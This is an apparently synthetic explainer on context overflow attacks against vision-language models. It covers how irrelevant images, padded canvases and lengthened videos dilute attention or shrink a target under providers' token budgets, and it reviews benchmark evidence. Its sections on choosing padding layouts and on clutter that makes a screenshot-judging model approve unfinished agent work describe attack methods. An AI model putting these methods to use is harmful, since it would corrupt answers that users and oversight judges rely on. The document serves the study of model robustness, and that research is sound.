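# Context overflow attacks on vision-language models

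## What a context overflow attack is and how vision-language models read images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A context overflow attack adds irrelevant visual content to that input, which makes the model answer a question worse even though the evidence for the answer is still there. Suppose an employee photographs a restaurant receipt and asks the model, "What is the total amount on this receipt?" The model gives the right figure. The employee then sends the same photograph and question along with a street scene, a picture of a cat and three holiday pictures, and the model gives a wrong figure.

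The receipt case is an illustration. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) uses its question as a sample prompt in a test of how models reason about text in pictures, but that test adds no unrelated images. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) document a failure of this form in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*. Shown one photograph, their model picked the correct caption, "yellow tulips". When the researchers added a second photograph, of red roses, the model picked "yellow tulips and red roses". When they used blue irises as the second image, the wrong answer became tulips and irises, and when they used sunflowers, it became tulips and sunflowers.

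Park and colleagues studied how models handle several images, without an adversary trying to fool them. Most of the evidence on this subject also comes from experiments without an adversary. Researchers usually draw the extra images at random or take them from an existing test set, and much less is known about images that an adversary picks to do harm.

### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a projector, and a language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA, an open model from 2023, with making this design standard, and lists InternVL and Qwen-VL among the model families that adopted it.

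Many of the experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) gave it images of 448 by 448 pixels. The model cuts each image into 32 rows of 32 square patches, or 1,024 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers that reflects what the patch shows and some of its surroundings. The projector then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length as the vectors the language model uses for pieces of words. Each merged vector is a visual token, which represents a small patch of the image in the model's input sequence. An image of this size becomes 256 visual tokens, each covering a square of 28 by 28 pixels that can contain several characters of small print.

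After that, the language model takes in images and text through the same context. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the patch vectors enter the context like the embedding of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Several images become consecutive blocks of visual tokens, usually followed by the question. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 1,280 visual tokens per image, so six images could put 7,680 visual tokens before a one-line question. Special tokens mark where each image begins and ends. They help the model keep images apart, but *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) found that they do not fully stop information from mixing between images.

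The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token collect information from itself and the tokens before it. The model computes a score for each pair of tokens, which measures how well the earlier token matches what the later one needs. It then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(*s<sub>m</sub>*)

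Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score of token *j*, and the sum runs over all available tokens. The collecting token receives an average of the others' contents, weighted this way. Because the weights add up to 1, any weight given to a new token reduces the total weight on the old ones.

In a toy example, a word of the question attends only to image tokens. The receipt and five unrelated pictures have 256 tokens each, and each token scores 2 for the receipt and 0 for the other pictures. The receipt gets all the attention when it is the only image, but e²/(e² + 5), or about 60%, when the five pictures are added. It would keep 92% if its tokens scored 4, and a sixth if they scored 0 like the rest. Attention dilution is this fall in the relevant image's share of attention as other tokens are added, and Huynh and colleagues measured it in Qwen2.5-VL. Real models run many such calculations in parallel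 in every layer, with scores that change from layer to layer, so the toy numbers can't be used to predict how any particular system behaves.

A smaller share of the weight does not by itself make an answer wrong, since 60% may be enough to convey the total. But the other 40% brings in the contents of the unrelated pictures, and Park's model gave answers that included such contents, in its case roses and irises.

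Finally, the model uses the vector at the last position in the sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. It outputs one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer may be a single letter.

Some newer models don't fit this description. Gemma 4 12B Unified has no separate vision encoder and projects patches more or less directly into the language model, with one visual token for each square of 48 by 48 pixels, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026). *ReLoop-UME* (2026) reports that only six of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B use full attention. The other 18 use linear attention, which takes less compute and to which the formula above does not apply as it stands. Results from Qwen2.5-VL may therefore not apply unchanged to such designs.

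### Three conditions

The target is the image, or region of an image, that holds the evidence for the answer. A distractor is visual or textual content that is irrelevant to the question and does not change the correct answer. Adding distractors counts as a context overflow attack if the target is still present. If the added content were relevant, removed the target, or changed the correct answer, a wrong answer might only mean that the model had been given a harder or different question.

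These conditions are harder to meet than they look. If the employee's other pictures include a second receipt, "What is the total amount on this receipt?" no longer has one right answer, and the third condition fails. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Document Haystacks*, faced this problem when building a test with up to 1,000 documents per question. A question such as "What is the table number?" fits many documents, so they discarded such questions and kept those that name something unique, such as an article's title. This left 264 usable questions from two large datasets.

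Sharma, Saxon and Wang (2024), in *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks*, kept the questions and filtered the images instead. They had GPT-4 list the five main things in each picture, and treated a question as potentially ambiguous if the lists overlapped. Huynh and colleagues were stricter. For computer-drawn scenes, they could check the exact contents of each candidate. For photographs in three other test sets, they showed each candidate alone to a vision-language model, asked whether it could support an answer, and redrew the whole set if any image could. Some errors presumably slipped through, since a model did the vetting. They also reworded questions that pointed at one picture, changing "How many organs are in the image?" to "How many organs are there?", and used the new wording in the single-image version too, so that wording could not explain a difference between the versions.

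Distractors can also be inside the target image. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) adds a true but useless annotation to a mathematical figure. Its instructions for making the annotation forbid covering or altering any fact that the solution needs, and forbid using the correct answer as the distracting value. These rules help maintain the second and third conditions, which a careless edit to the figure could easily break.

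### What overflows

The word "overflow" can refer to three different events, and only one of them is an overflow in the ordinary sense.

An input may exceed the model's context window, a hard limit on the number of visual and text tokens it accepts in one request. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a limit of 256K tokens for Qwen3-VL, a successor to Qwen2.5-VL. Chen and colleagues made smaller versions of their test, with 100 and 200 documents, partly because 1,000 page images strained the context length of the models they had. What happens past the limit depends on the system. AWS's *Context window overflow* describes a buffer that drops its oldest tokens as new ones arrive, and also mentions systems that return an error. If the dropped tokens are the receipt, the model has no access to the total, and the second condition no longer holds by the time it starts to answer.

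The target may instead lose resolution. Many systems have a token budget, a limit on the visual tokens per image, and they shrink or reject images that exceed it. A receipt that fills a 448-by-448 image gets 256 visual tokens from Qwen2.5-VL. If the receipt fills one cell of a four-by-four collage scaled to the same size, it gets 16. A person could still read the receipt in the original file, but the version the model receives may be too blurry to read. How soon this happens depends on each provider's resizing rules.

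The target can also arrive intact, within every limit, and still have to compete with other tokens for attention. Huynh and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate this case. They first checked that their cap of 1,280 tokens per image lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on single images by at most half a percentage point, and made sure that nothing was cut off. Five distractors still lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across three models and five test sets. When they replaced the distractors with solid black images of the same dimensions, which use as many tokens, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. So the number of tokens explains about a quarter of the loss in their tests, and the content of the images explains most of the rest.

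That result makes "overflow" a slightly misleading name for the effect, since a model can give the wrong total even when most of its context window is free.

### Who could do it, and what counts as success

The attacker in this threat model can add visual content but cannot alter the target, the question or the model. Anyone who supplies part of a model's visual input is in this position. A person who files an expense claim chooses the attachments. If someone publishes a web page or adds a document to a shared collection, a system may retrieve it alongside the target when answering a question. Whoever supplies a video decides how much irrelevant footage surrounds the few frames that matter. On a computer screen, the attacker may control only a small part, such as the banner advertisement in NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*.

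Software agents produce screenshots in long series. *SeekJudge* (2026) tested a model that judges from screenshots whether an agent finished its task. The test used 123 cases that a single screenshot could settle, and always included that screenshot. As more screenshots from the same session were added, the judge's F1 score (a measure that combines missed successes and false approvals) fell from 68 to 61. Noise images with the same number of tokens caused no such fall. The extra screenshots also made the judge more likely to approve. No one had chosen them to deceive the judge, but this is the kind of error a dishonest party would want.

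An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still send distractors, and even randomly chosen ones lower accuracy. An attacker who knows the question can look for pictures that resemble the target but don't answer the question. With a copy of the model (open-box access), an attacker could also test candidate distractors in advance. Each additional piece of knowledge seems likely to make the attack stronger, but most benchmarks choose distractors at random, so they cannot measure by how much. Huynh and colleagues name the effect of particular distractor properties as an open question.

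An attack's success is measured by how far accuracy drops when distractors are added to the same questions. If a model misreads the receipt when it is alone, the attack did not cause that error. For Qwen2.5-VL, Huynh and colleagues report 80.5% accuracy with the target alone and 67.4% with five distractors, a drop of 13.1 points.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the scoring rule. Huynh and colleagues put each multiple-choice question to the model several times, rotating the options so that the correct one appeared in every position. They report average accuracy across the rotations and circular accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right every time. On questions about the sizes of objects in computer-drawn scenes, five distractors lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy from 87.7% to 67.7% and its circular accuracy from 70.7% to 36.4%. The same answers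 give a drop of 20 points under one rule and 34 under the other, so figures from papers that score differently aren't directly comparable.

A claim about a deliberate attacker also requires comparing the attacker's distractors with an equal number of randomly drawn ones. Otherwise, harm that any clutter would cause looks like the result of the attacker's skill.

### Related attacks and the unsettled name

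Several other attacks also work through images. Pixel perturbations change the target itself by amounts too small for a person to notice. The attacker usually computes them with access to the model's internals; *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for instance, assumes full access to the vision encoder. A context overflow attack leaves the target's content unchanged and adds other content in plain view. Instructions hidden in an image are a form of prompt injection, which *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes as manipulating the structure, instructions or information in a prompt to force unexpected output. The content added in a context overflow attack, such as a picture of a cat, need not contain instructions. Other images, as in *Hidden Tail* (2025), make a model produce very long outputs to waste computing resources, while the visible answer can remain good. One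 image could combine several of these attacks, and a drop in accuracy would then not show which of them had caused it.

The name "context overflow attack" is not settled. Most of the research does not describe the problem as an attack, and a search for "overflow" would miss nearly all of it. Sharma and colleagues call models "easily distracted", and Huynh and colleagues write about visual distraction. *MoGround* (2026) uses "modality distraction", which includes cases where irrelevant text changes an answer the model got right from the image alone. Park and colleagues use "cross-image information leakage", a narrower term for mixing up content from different images.

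The closest terms in security writing concern prompts in general. AWS uses "context window overflow" to mean exceeding the hard limit, counting the system's own instructions and any retrieved material along with the user's text. IBM's public catalogue of risks, the AI Risk Atlas, has had an entry for a "context overload attack" since at least June 2025. The entry, *Context overload attack risk for AI*, classes it as a prompt attack and defines it by an excess of tokens, without mentioning images or a target that stays in place. IBM's term also covers a wider range of consequences, including making a model more vulnerable to misuse.

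## How padding uses up an image's pixel and token budget

When a provider shrinks an image to fit its token budget, everything in the image gets smaller. Someone can therefore make the provider shrink a receipt by surrounding it with clutter, without altering the receipt's own pixels.

Padding only works inside a single image. The budgets apply to each image separately, so a receipt sent alongside five holiday pictures in separate files keeps its full size. The attacker needs to control what surrounds the target, such as the rest of a collage, a scanned page or a screen.

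### What the providers do with a large image

The rules below come from the providers' documentation as of autumn 2026. Most of it is undated, but it covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, uses square patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* gives the number of visual tokens as

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. Older models, on what Anthropic calls the standard tier, accept 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. Claude shrinks anything larger to the biggest size that satisfies both limits and keeps the picture's proportions. The token limit is usually the one that matters. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, which is within the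 standard tier's edge limit, but it would cost 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. Claude reduces it to 924 by 1,307, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. An ordinary page can thus be over budget before anyone adds clutter to it.

OpenAI divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. At "high" detail, GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-5.6 models shrink an image to at most 2,500 patches. At "original" detail, the default, they keep its full size (up to 65,535 pixels a side), and the service rejects the request if the image needs more than 30,000 patches.

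For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists maximum token counts instead of a patch size. The default is about 1,120 tokens per image, and developers can change this to 280, 560 or 2,240.

Qwen's models are available both as a paid service and as files that anyone can run. On the service, most accept up to 16 million pixels per image and use one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, plus two more per image, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* (April 2026). Anyone who runs the open files can set a much lower limit. One configuration file on Hugging Face, for a Qwen3-VL model that ranks search results, lists a size limit of 16,777,216 pixels alongside a maximum of 1,310,720, which is equal to 1,280 visual tokens. Google's open Gemma 4 also lets the operator choose a budget, between 70 and 1,120 tokens, according to Google's *Vision understanding*.

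### A receipt on a crowded canvas

Suppose a photograph of a receipt measures 1,092 by 1,092 pixels. On Claude's standard tier it uses 39 × 39 = 1,521 tokens, just under the limit, so Claude leaves it at full size. Someone then places the photograph on a canvas of 4,368 by 4,368 pixels, four times as wide and high, and fills the rest with street scenes and cats. The canvas would need 156 × 156 = 24,336 tokens. The largest square that fits the budget has 39 patches a side, so Claude shrinks the canvas to 1,092 by 1,092 pixels.

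The receipt shrinks by the same factor, to 273 pixels a side. That is 9.75 patches in each direction, or about 95 visual tokens by area, though the receipt touches at least 100 patches and shares some of them with the clutter. A printed digit that was 24 pixels tall is now 6. Each visual token covers a square that was 112 pixels wide in the original, enough to hold several lines of small print.

On the high-resolution tier, the largest square within the budget is 69 patches, or 1,932 pixels, a side and uses 4,761 tokens. The receipt is left with 483 pixels a side, or about 298 tokens. The digit is between 10 and 11 pixels tall and may well be readable.

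The general rule follows from the areas. Let *T* be the number of tokens the target needs when it is alone, *B* the budget, and *p* the factor by which the clutter enlarges each side. The enlarged image needs about *p*²*T* tokens. As long as that is less than *B*, nothing shrinks and the target keeps all its tokens. Beyond that point the provider shrinks the image until the total is about *B*, and the target, which fills 1/*p*² of the area, gets 1/*p*² of the tokens:

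tokens left for the target ≈ min(*T*, *B*/*p*²)

If the target alone already fills the budget, *B* and *T* are about equal and the target keeps 1/*p*² of its tokens. The receipt nearly fills the standard tier's budget, using 1,521 of 1,568 tokens, so with *p* = 4 it keeps about a sixteenth of them. The high-resolution tier allows 4,784 tokens, so the receipt starts to shrink only when *p* exceeds √(4,784/1,521), or about 1.8. Beyond that, its token count is also proportional to 1/*p*², and each doubling of *p* removes three quarters of its remaining tokens. Letter height falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/*p*.

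The formula gives 98 and 299 tokens for the two tiers, slightly more than the exact figures of 95 and 298, because a real image has to fit a whole number of patches.

The arrangement of the padding also affects how many tokens the receipt gets. If the attacker arranges the receipt and three pictures of the same size in a two-by-two grid, the standard tier leaves the receipt 546 pixels a side, worth about 380 tokens. If the same four pictures stand in a row, the image is 4,368 pixels long, and Claude shrinks it to 1,568 by 392 pixels to meet the edge limit. This leaves the receipt about 196 tokens and half of the token budget unused. Both layouts contain the same amount of clutter, so an attacker who knows the edge limit would choose the row.

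Claude does not accept images over 8,000 pixels on a side, which limits how much padding can shrink the receipt. On a square canvas of that size, the receipt would be about 149 pixels wide with 28 tokens on the standard tier, and 264 pixels wide with 89 tokens on the high-resolution tier. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels, but the warning concerns whole images, so it is only a rough guide for a receipt inside a larger one.

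### The same canvas on other systems

The table applies the other providers' rules to the same receipt and canvas. The figures are calculated from the published rules, not measured inside the models. The Gemini figures assume that the tokens are spread evenly over the image.

| System and setting | Receipt alone | Whole canvas | Receipt's share of the canvas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,521 | 1,521 | 95 |
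| Claude, high-resolution tier | 1,521 | 4,761 | 298 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,225 | 2,500 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" (the default) | 1,225 | 18,769 | about 1,165 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | up to 1,120 | up to 1,120 | about 70 |
| Qwen3-VL, limit of 16.8 million pixels | about 1,165 | about 16,400 | about 1,024 |
| Qwen3-VL, limit of 1.3 million pixels | about 1,165 | up to 1,280 | about 80 |

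In the same picture, the receipt can get 70 tokens on one system and over a thousand on another. With an open model such as Qwen3-VL, the pixel limit matters more than the choice of model, because changing one line in a configuration file can change the receipt's token count by a factor of about 13. Readers therefore need to know the pixel limit used in any test of Qwen3-VL.

Newer models also tend to shrink images less. By default, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o use an older rule that first fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square and then reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels. The receipt would be 768 pixels wide alone and 192 on the canvas. GPT-5.4 defaults to the "high" rule, which would leave the receipt 400 pixels wide on the canvas. GPT-5.5 allows 10,000 patches by default, which would leave it 800 pixels wide, and GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra would not shrink it at all. Results on the older models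 may therefore overstate how much damage the same canvas does today, at least through shrinking.

Published rules don't always match what a service does. Google's *Understand and count tokens* still describes another method, which cuts images of more than 384 pixels into tiles of 768 by 768 and counts 258 tokens for each. By that rule the canvas would need 36 tiles and 9,288 tokens, and the receipt would lose little detail. That is hard to reconcile with a default maximum of about 1,120 tokens. *Gemini_api_image_url file size and token count is not match*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes sending Gemini 2.5 Flash an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. The tile rule gives 3,870 tokens for that image, but the service counted 258. This is one user's report about an older model, but it is a good reason to check the token count returned with each answer before drawing conclusions about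 resolution.

### When the image keeps its full size

A provider that doesn't shrink the canvas avoids the blurring but has to process a longer input. At GPT-6 Astra's default setting, the receipt alone is 1,225 patches and the canvas is 18,769, about 15 times as many. In a model that uses full attention in every layer, the number of token pairs to score grows with the square of the length, so the canvas would have about 235 times as many image-token pairs as the receipt. Other parts of the computation grow in proportion to the length, so the total increase would be somewhere in between. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's design, so this estimate is only an indication.

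Longer inputs cost more because OpenAI charges 1.2 tokens for each patch on these models, which comes to 1,470 tokens for the receipt and 22,523 for the canvas. Image tokens also count toward a customer's tokens-per-minute limit, so someone who sends many such canvases could slow down or block a service for its other users, even if every answer were correct.

Shrinking the image caps its cost. On Claude's standard tier, the receipt and the canvas both use 1,521 tokens, or about $1.52 per thousand images at the price of Claude Haiku 4.5 ($1 per million input tokens), so the operator would see no difference on the invoice. On Claude Opus 5.5, which is in the high-resolution tier and costs $4 per million input tokens, padding would raise the cost of a thousand images from about $6.08 to $19.04.

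Even when a receipt is legible, the model still divides its attention between the receipt and the clutter. Only experiments on crowded images can show how often the model then answers correctly.

### Requests that fail, and images that disappear

The provider refuses requests that exceed certain limits. For GPT-6 Astra at "original" detail, the limit is 30,000 patches, which a square canvas reaches at 5,536 pixels a side. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image, which needs 35,344 patches on GPT-5.6. The service rejects the image at "original" detail, but at "high" detail it shrinks the image to 2,500 patches and accepts it.

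A refused request interrupts the service but produces no answer, so it isn't a context overflow attack in the sense used here. If the application then retried at "high" detail, however, the receipt on that canvas would be about 291 pixels wide, with about 83 patches, and the attacker would still have managed to blur it.

Claude normally shrinks oversized images without notice, but a developer can ask for an error instead. The error message gives the largest size that fits, and a program that simply rescales the image to that size and resends it loses just as much detail. The only images Claude never shrinks are screenshots that a software agent returns through Anthropic's tools for operating a computer or a browser. The service rejects any screenshot above the limits, so the application has to resize it, with the same consequences for small text.

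Anthropic's API also limits the number of images per request, to 100 for models with a context window of 200,000 tokens and 600 for other models. If a request has more than 20 images, a stricter size limit applies to all of them, and Anthropic advises keeping both sides of each image within 3,000 pixels. An attacker could exploit this by adding a small picture. For example, if a request already holds 20 images, including a receipt photographed at 4,000 pixels, one more picture of any size makes the whole request fail. Reducing the receipt to 3,000 pixels prevents this and loses almost no detail, since Claude would shrink it to 2,576 pixels or less anyway.

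Images from earlier in a conversation count toward these numbers whenever the application resends them, and each request to Anthropic's API contains the full history. An agent that takes a screenshot at every step will pass 20 images during an ordinary task, even without an attacker.

The images must also fit in the context window. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* lists models that accept up to 2,048 images and have context windows of a million tokens. An image of 16.8 million pixels takes about 16,400 tokens, so about 61 of them fill the window, well before the attacker reaches the image limit.

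Software handles input over the limit in different ways. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* states only that all images and text together must not exceed the maximum input. According to Google Cloud's *Image understanding*, Google's web console for trying out prompts cuts off whatever exceeds the limit. Other applications drop their oldest messages or images, like the buffer that AWS describes. If the receipt is cut off or dropped, the model may still guess a total.

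Such a loss can also happen when the context window has room left. In one of Gemini's video modes, the application must resend the record of earlier processing steps with each new question. Google warns that if the application leaves those steps out, the service returns no error, but the video context is lost and answers to later questions get much worse. To a user this would look the same as a distracted model, so an investigator would have to check the request to tell the difference.

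### Padding a video with irrelevant footage

Software converts a video into still frames before the model receives it, and the effect of padding depends on how the software picks those frames. Alibaba's service takes two frames per second by default, and developers can also set a maximum number of frames. If a video would exceed that maximum, the software spaces the allowed frames evenly across the whole video, including the parts that don't matter.

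For example, a copy of a Qwen3-VL configuration on GitCode sets the maximum at 768 frames. A video sampled at two frames per second reaches that limit after 6 minutes and 24 seconds. Suppose a five-minute video shows the receipt for 10 seconds. The model gets 600 frames, 20 of which show the receipt. If someone adds irrelevant footage until the video lasts two hours, the model gets 768 frames spaced about 9.4 seconds apart, and only one of them, occasionally two, shows the receipt.

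In general, if the useful scene lasts *d* seconds in a video of *L* seconds, with a normal rate of *r* frames per second and a maximum of *N* frames:

useful frames ≈ *d* × min(*r*, *N*/*L*)

Once the maximum applies, doubling the video's length halves the number of useful frames. Chance can then determine whether any frame captures a short scene. If the receipt is visible for 4 seconds, the five-minute video contains 8 frames of it, but the two-hour version has only a 43% chance of including even one. If no frame shows the receipt, the model never receives the evidence, even though it is still in the file. A wrong answer is then evidence about the sampling rather than the model's attention.

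Extra footage can reduce the detail in each frame as well as the number of frames left for the original video. VeOmni's *Multimodal Data Processing*, the manual for a software framework for training vision-language models, gives an example with a budget of about 2.9 million pixels for the whole video and at most 602,112 per frame. With four frames, each can have the full 602,112 pixels, equal to 768 visual tokens, but with sixteen, each gets only about 180,000 pixels and 230 tokens.

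Gemini's default method, by contrast, takes one frame per second however long the video is, so a 10-second scene keeps its 10 frames and the added footage makes the input longer. Google estimates about 100 tokens per second at low resolution and 300 at high resolution, so a million-token window holds about three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high. In the GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash*, a comparison of settings for analysing television news, a half-hour broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high resolution, close to those estimates. Adding two hours of irrelevant footage at the low setting would use about 720,000 more of the operator's tokens per question.

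The low setting also gives each frame only about 70 tokens, as many as the receipt had left on the crowded canvas, but here they have to cover the entire frame. Google recommends the high setting, with 280 tokens per frame, for videos with dense text. But this setting fills the window three times as fast, so when an operator uses it to read small print in a video, less padding is needed to reach the limit.

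Some recent Gemini models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, can instead search through a video and load only the parts they need. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and about 7% higher quality on long videos. Irrelevant footage should use far fewer tokens in this mode if the model finds the right part. Google's figures don't cover footage chosen to mislead the search.

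## How much a crowded single image lowers accuracy

Clutter in an image shrinks the target and gives the model more to search through. To measure how much the search alone lowers accuracy, a researcher has to keep the target the same size in the image the model receives and change only what surrounds it.

For example, a researcher could fill the space around the receipt on its canvas of 4,368 by 4,368 pixels first with plain gray, then with street scenes and cats. The receipt would have the same position and number of visual tokens both times, so any difference in accuracy would come from the clutter. Comparing accuracy on the gray canvas with accuracy on the original photograph would show how much accuracy is lost to the lower resolution.

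A proper test would repeat this with many receipts and many fillings, some random and some picked to make the model fail.

The best-known tests of crowded images change several of these things at once, so it is hard to tell from their main results how much the clutter itself lowered accuracy.

### Crowded paintings

In *VisualOverload*, Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 37 models 2,720 questions about 150 old paintings. They looked for crowded paintings, with many figures and small stories going on at once, and scaled most of them to about 8.3 million pixels, the size of a 4K screen. Six people wrote the questions, none of which requires expert knowledge.

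| Question type | Questions | Example | o3 | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General scene | 1,388 | Are there animals in the scene? | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Counting | 559 | How many roses are lying on the floor? | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| Reasoning | 356 | Does capital punishment appear to be legal in this scene? | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Activity | 150 | What is a particular person doing? | 74.0% | 78.0% |
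| Color | 149 | What is the color of the left-most ship flag? | 69.8% | 80.5% |
| Reading text | 118 | What is the last name of the signature? | 61.0% | 72.9% |

Yes/no questions come in opposite pairs, such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?", and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score, 69.5%. Three strong open models scored between 22.8% and 29.2% without seeing the paintings, about what consistent guessing would give, so the questions depend on the pictures.

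The gap between o3's 99.4% on the easy questions and its 19.6% on the hard ones mostly shows that o3 fails on the same questions as other models. Gavrikov and colleagues sorted the questions into tiers after testing the models. They called a question easy if at least 90% of the models' responses to it were correct, hard if at most 20% were, and medium otherwise, which produced 986 easy, 1,304 medium and 430 hard questions. The models' average score on the hard tier therefore had to be 20% or lower, whatever the images looked like. A test with single objects on white backgrounds would also have a hard tier like this if it contained some questions that most models got wrong.

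The hard tier also consists mostly of questions about counting or reading text. Random guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions and yes/no pairs, and nothing on counting and text questions, which have free-form answers. It scores 3.7% on the hard tier, so about 85% of the scored items there must be of these two types.

Counting errors grew with the number of objects. Models usually undercounted, and some declined to count at all. Few errors were near misses, since accepting any answer within 10% of the truth raised average accuracy by only 1.6%. When reading text, models sometimes invented words, copied the wrong passage or corrected the painter's spelling, turning "accidunt" into "accident". Their answers to pairs of opposite questions were logically consistent for 83.3% of pairs about the general scene, but only 60.6% of pairs that required reasoning.

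Counting errors in crowded images don't fit the definition of a context overflow attack, though, because the crowd is relevant to the question. Adding people to a painting, for example, changes the correct answer to "How many people are there?"

Resolution explains some of the other errors. When the researchers gave InternVL3 models smaller copies of the paintings, the models read text much worse, but their answers about the general scene hardly changed. For most other question types, accuracy stopped rising above 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. But InternVL3 by default shrinks images much larger than that, so this comparison couldn't show whether more pixels would have helped.

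VisualOverload shows that models get many simple questions about crowded paintings wrong, but it can't show how much better they would do if the paintings were less crowded. That would take a control condition, such as asking the same question about a copy of the painting with everything irrelevant painted over. It's also unclear how current models would do, because in May 2026 the leaderboard on the *VisualOverload* project page still had o3 in first place and listed no newer frontier model.

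### Grids of small pictures

Accuracy fell much more steeply on an older test, MMNeedle. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack*, resized photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and stitched them into square grids. They gave the model one or ten such images and a caption describing one of the photographs. The model had to name the image, row and column where that photograph was. GPT-4o was right 97.00% of the time with ten plain photographs, but only 26.90% of the time when each of the ten images held a four-by-four grid.

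Several things changed at once. The number of candidates rose from 10 to 160, and the model had to find the row and column as well as the image. The photographs probably also shrank. Under the rule that OpenAI now documents for GPT-4o, the service reduces a four-by-four grid from 1,024 pixels wide to 768, which leaves each photograph 192 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues had chosen 256 pixels because neither people nor models could reliably recognize smaller versions.

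The table lists GPT-4o's results for all the layouts. The widths in the third column are calculated from OpenAI's current rule.

| Layout | Candidates | Likely width of each photograph | Correct location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 plain photographs | 10 | 256 pixels | 97.00% |
| 1 grid of 2 × 2 | 4 | 256 pixels | 94.60% |
| 10 grids of 2 × 2 | 40 | 256 pixels | 81.80% |
| 1 grid of 4 × 4 | 16 | 192 pixels | 83.00% |
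| 10 grids of 4 × 4 | 160 | 192 pixels | 26.90% |
| 1 grid of 8 × 8 | 64 | 96 pixels | 19.00% |
| 10 grids of 8 × 8 | 640 | 96 pixels | 1.00% |

With four-by-four grids, accuracy falls from 83.00% for one grid to 26.90% for ten. The photographs are the same size in both cases, so shrinking doesn't explain the drop. Having more photographs to search therefore lowers accuracy a lot, even if part of the drop comes from also having to identify the right grid. Size and layout matter too, because GPT-4o did worse with 64 candidates in one eight-by-eight grid than with 160 candidates that were each twice as wide.

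Part of the difficulty was naming the exact location. With ten four-by-four grids, GPT-4o named the right image 45.00% of the time but the right cell only 26.90%. Someone who asks for the total on a receipt doesn't need to know which row it is in, so some of these errors would not matter in an attack.

Wang and colleagues also tried captions that matched none of the photographs. GPT-4o recognized this 89.40% of the time with ten plain photographs and 1.30% with ten four-by-four grids. Otherwise it named a location, so a user could not have told from the answer that the search had failed.

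EmojiGrid looks better suited to separating clutter from resolution, because a program draws every picture. In *Beyond Counting*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues made 500 emoji grids, typically 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 cells, and controlled the share of cells that hold an emoji. That share is below 30% in 17 images and spread almost evenly between 30% and 100% in the rest. The best of 25 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 73.37% of the questions correctly, while three people scored 94.05% on a sample of 50 images.

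However, Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy at each density, and the sizes of the grids and emojis vary too, so their published results can't separate the effect of density from that of resolution. Other researchers could try to do so with the same images, by comparing grids with equal cell sizes but different densities. They would have to leave out counting questions, for the same reason as with the paintings.

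### Small targets in large images

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured how shrinking an image affects a model's ability to read text when there is almost no clutter. They printed random five-character codes on plain gray canvases, in capitals from 4 to 128 pixels tall, and drew a red ring around each code so the model didn't have to search for it. On a canvas 1,024 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half of the codes when the letters were 4.2 pixels tall. On a canvas 8,000 pixels wide, which the service shrinks, the letters had to be 12.0 pixels tall for the model to read half. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a setting equivalent to its default, the required height rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels.

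These letters are small compared with the digits on the padded receipt, which were 24 pixels tall before shrinking. Under Claude's standard limit, Sonnet needed letters 9.9 pixels tall on a canvas 4,096 pixels wide, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 needed 12.5. The receipt's canvas is somewhat larger and a real receipt may be blurred, but a current Claude model could probably still read the total if the rest of the canvas were blank. If it got the total wrong on the crowded canvas, the clutter would be a more likely cause than the shrinking.

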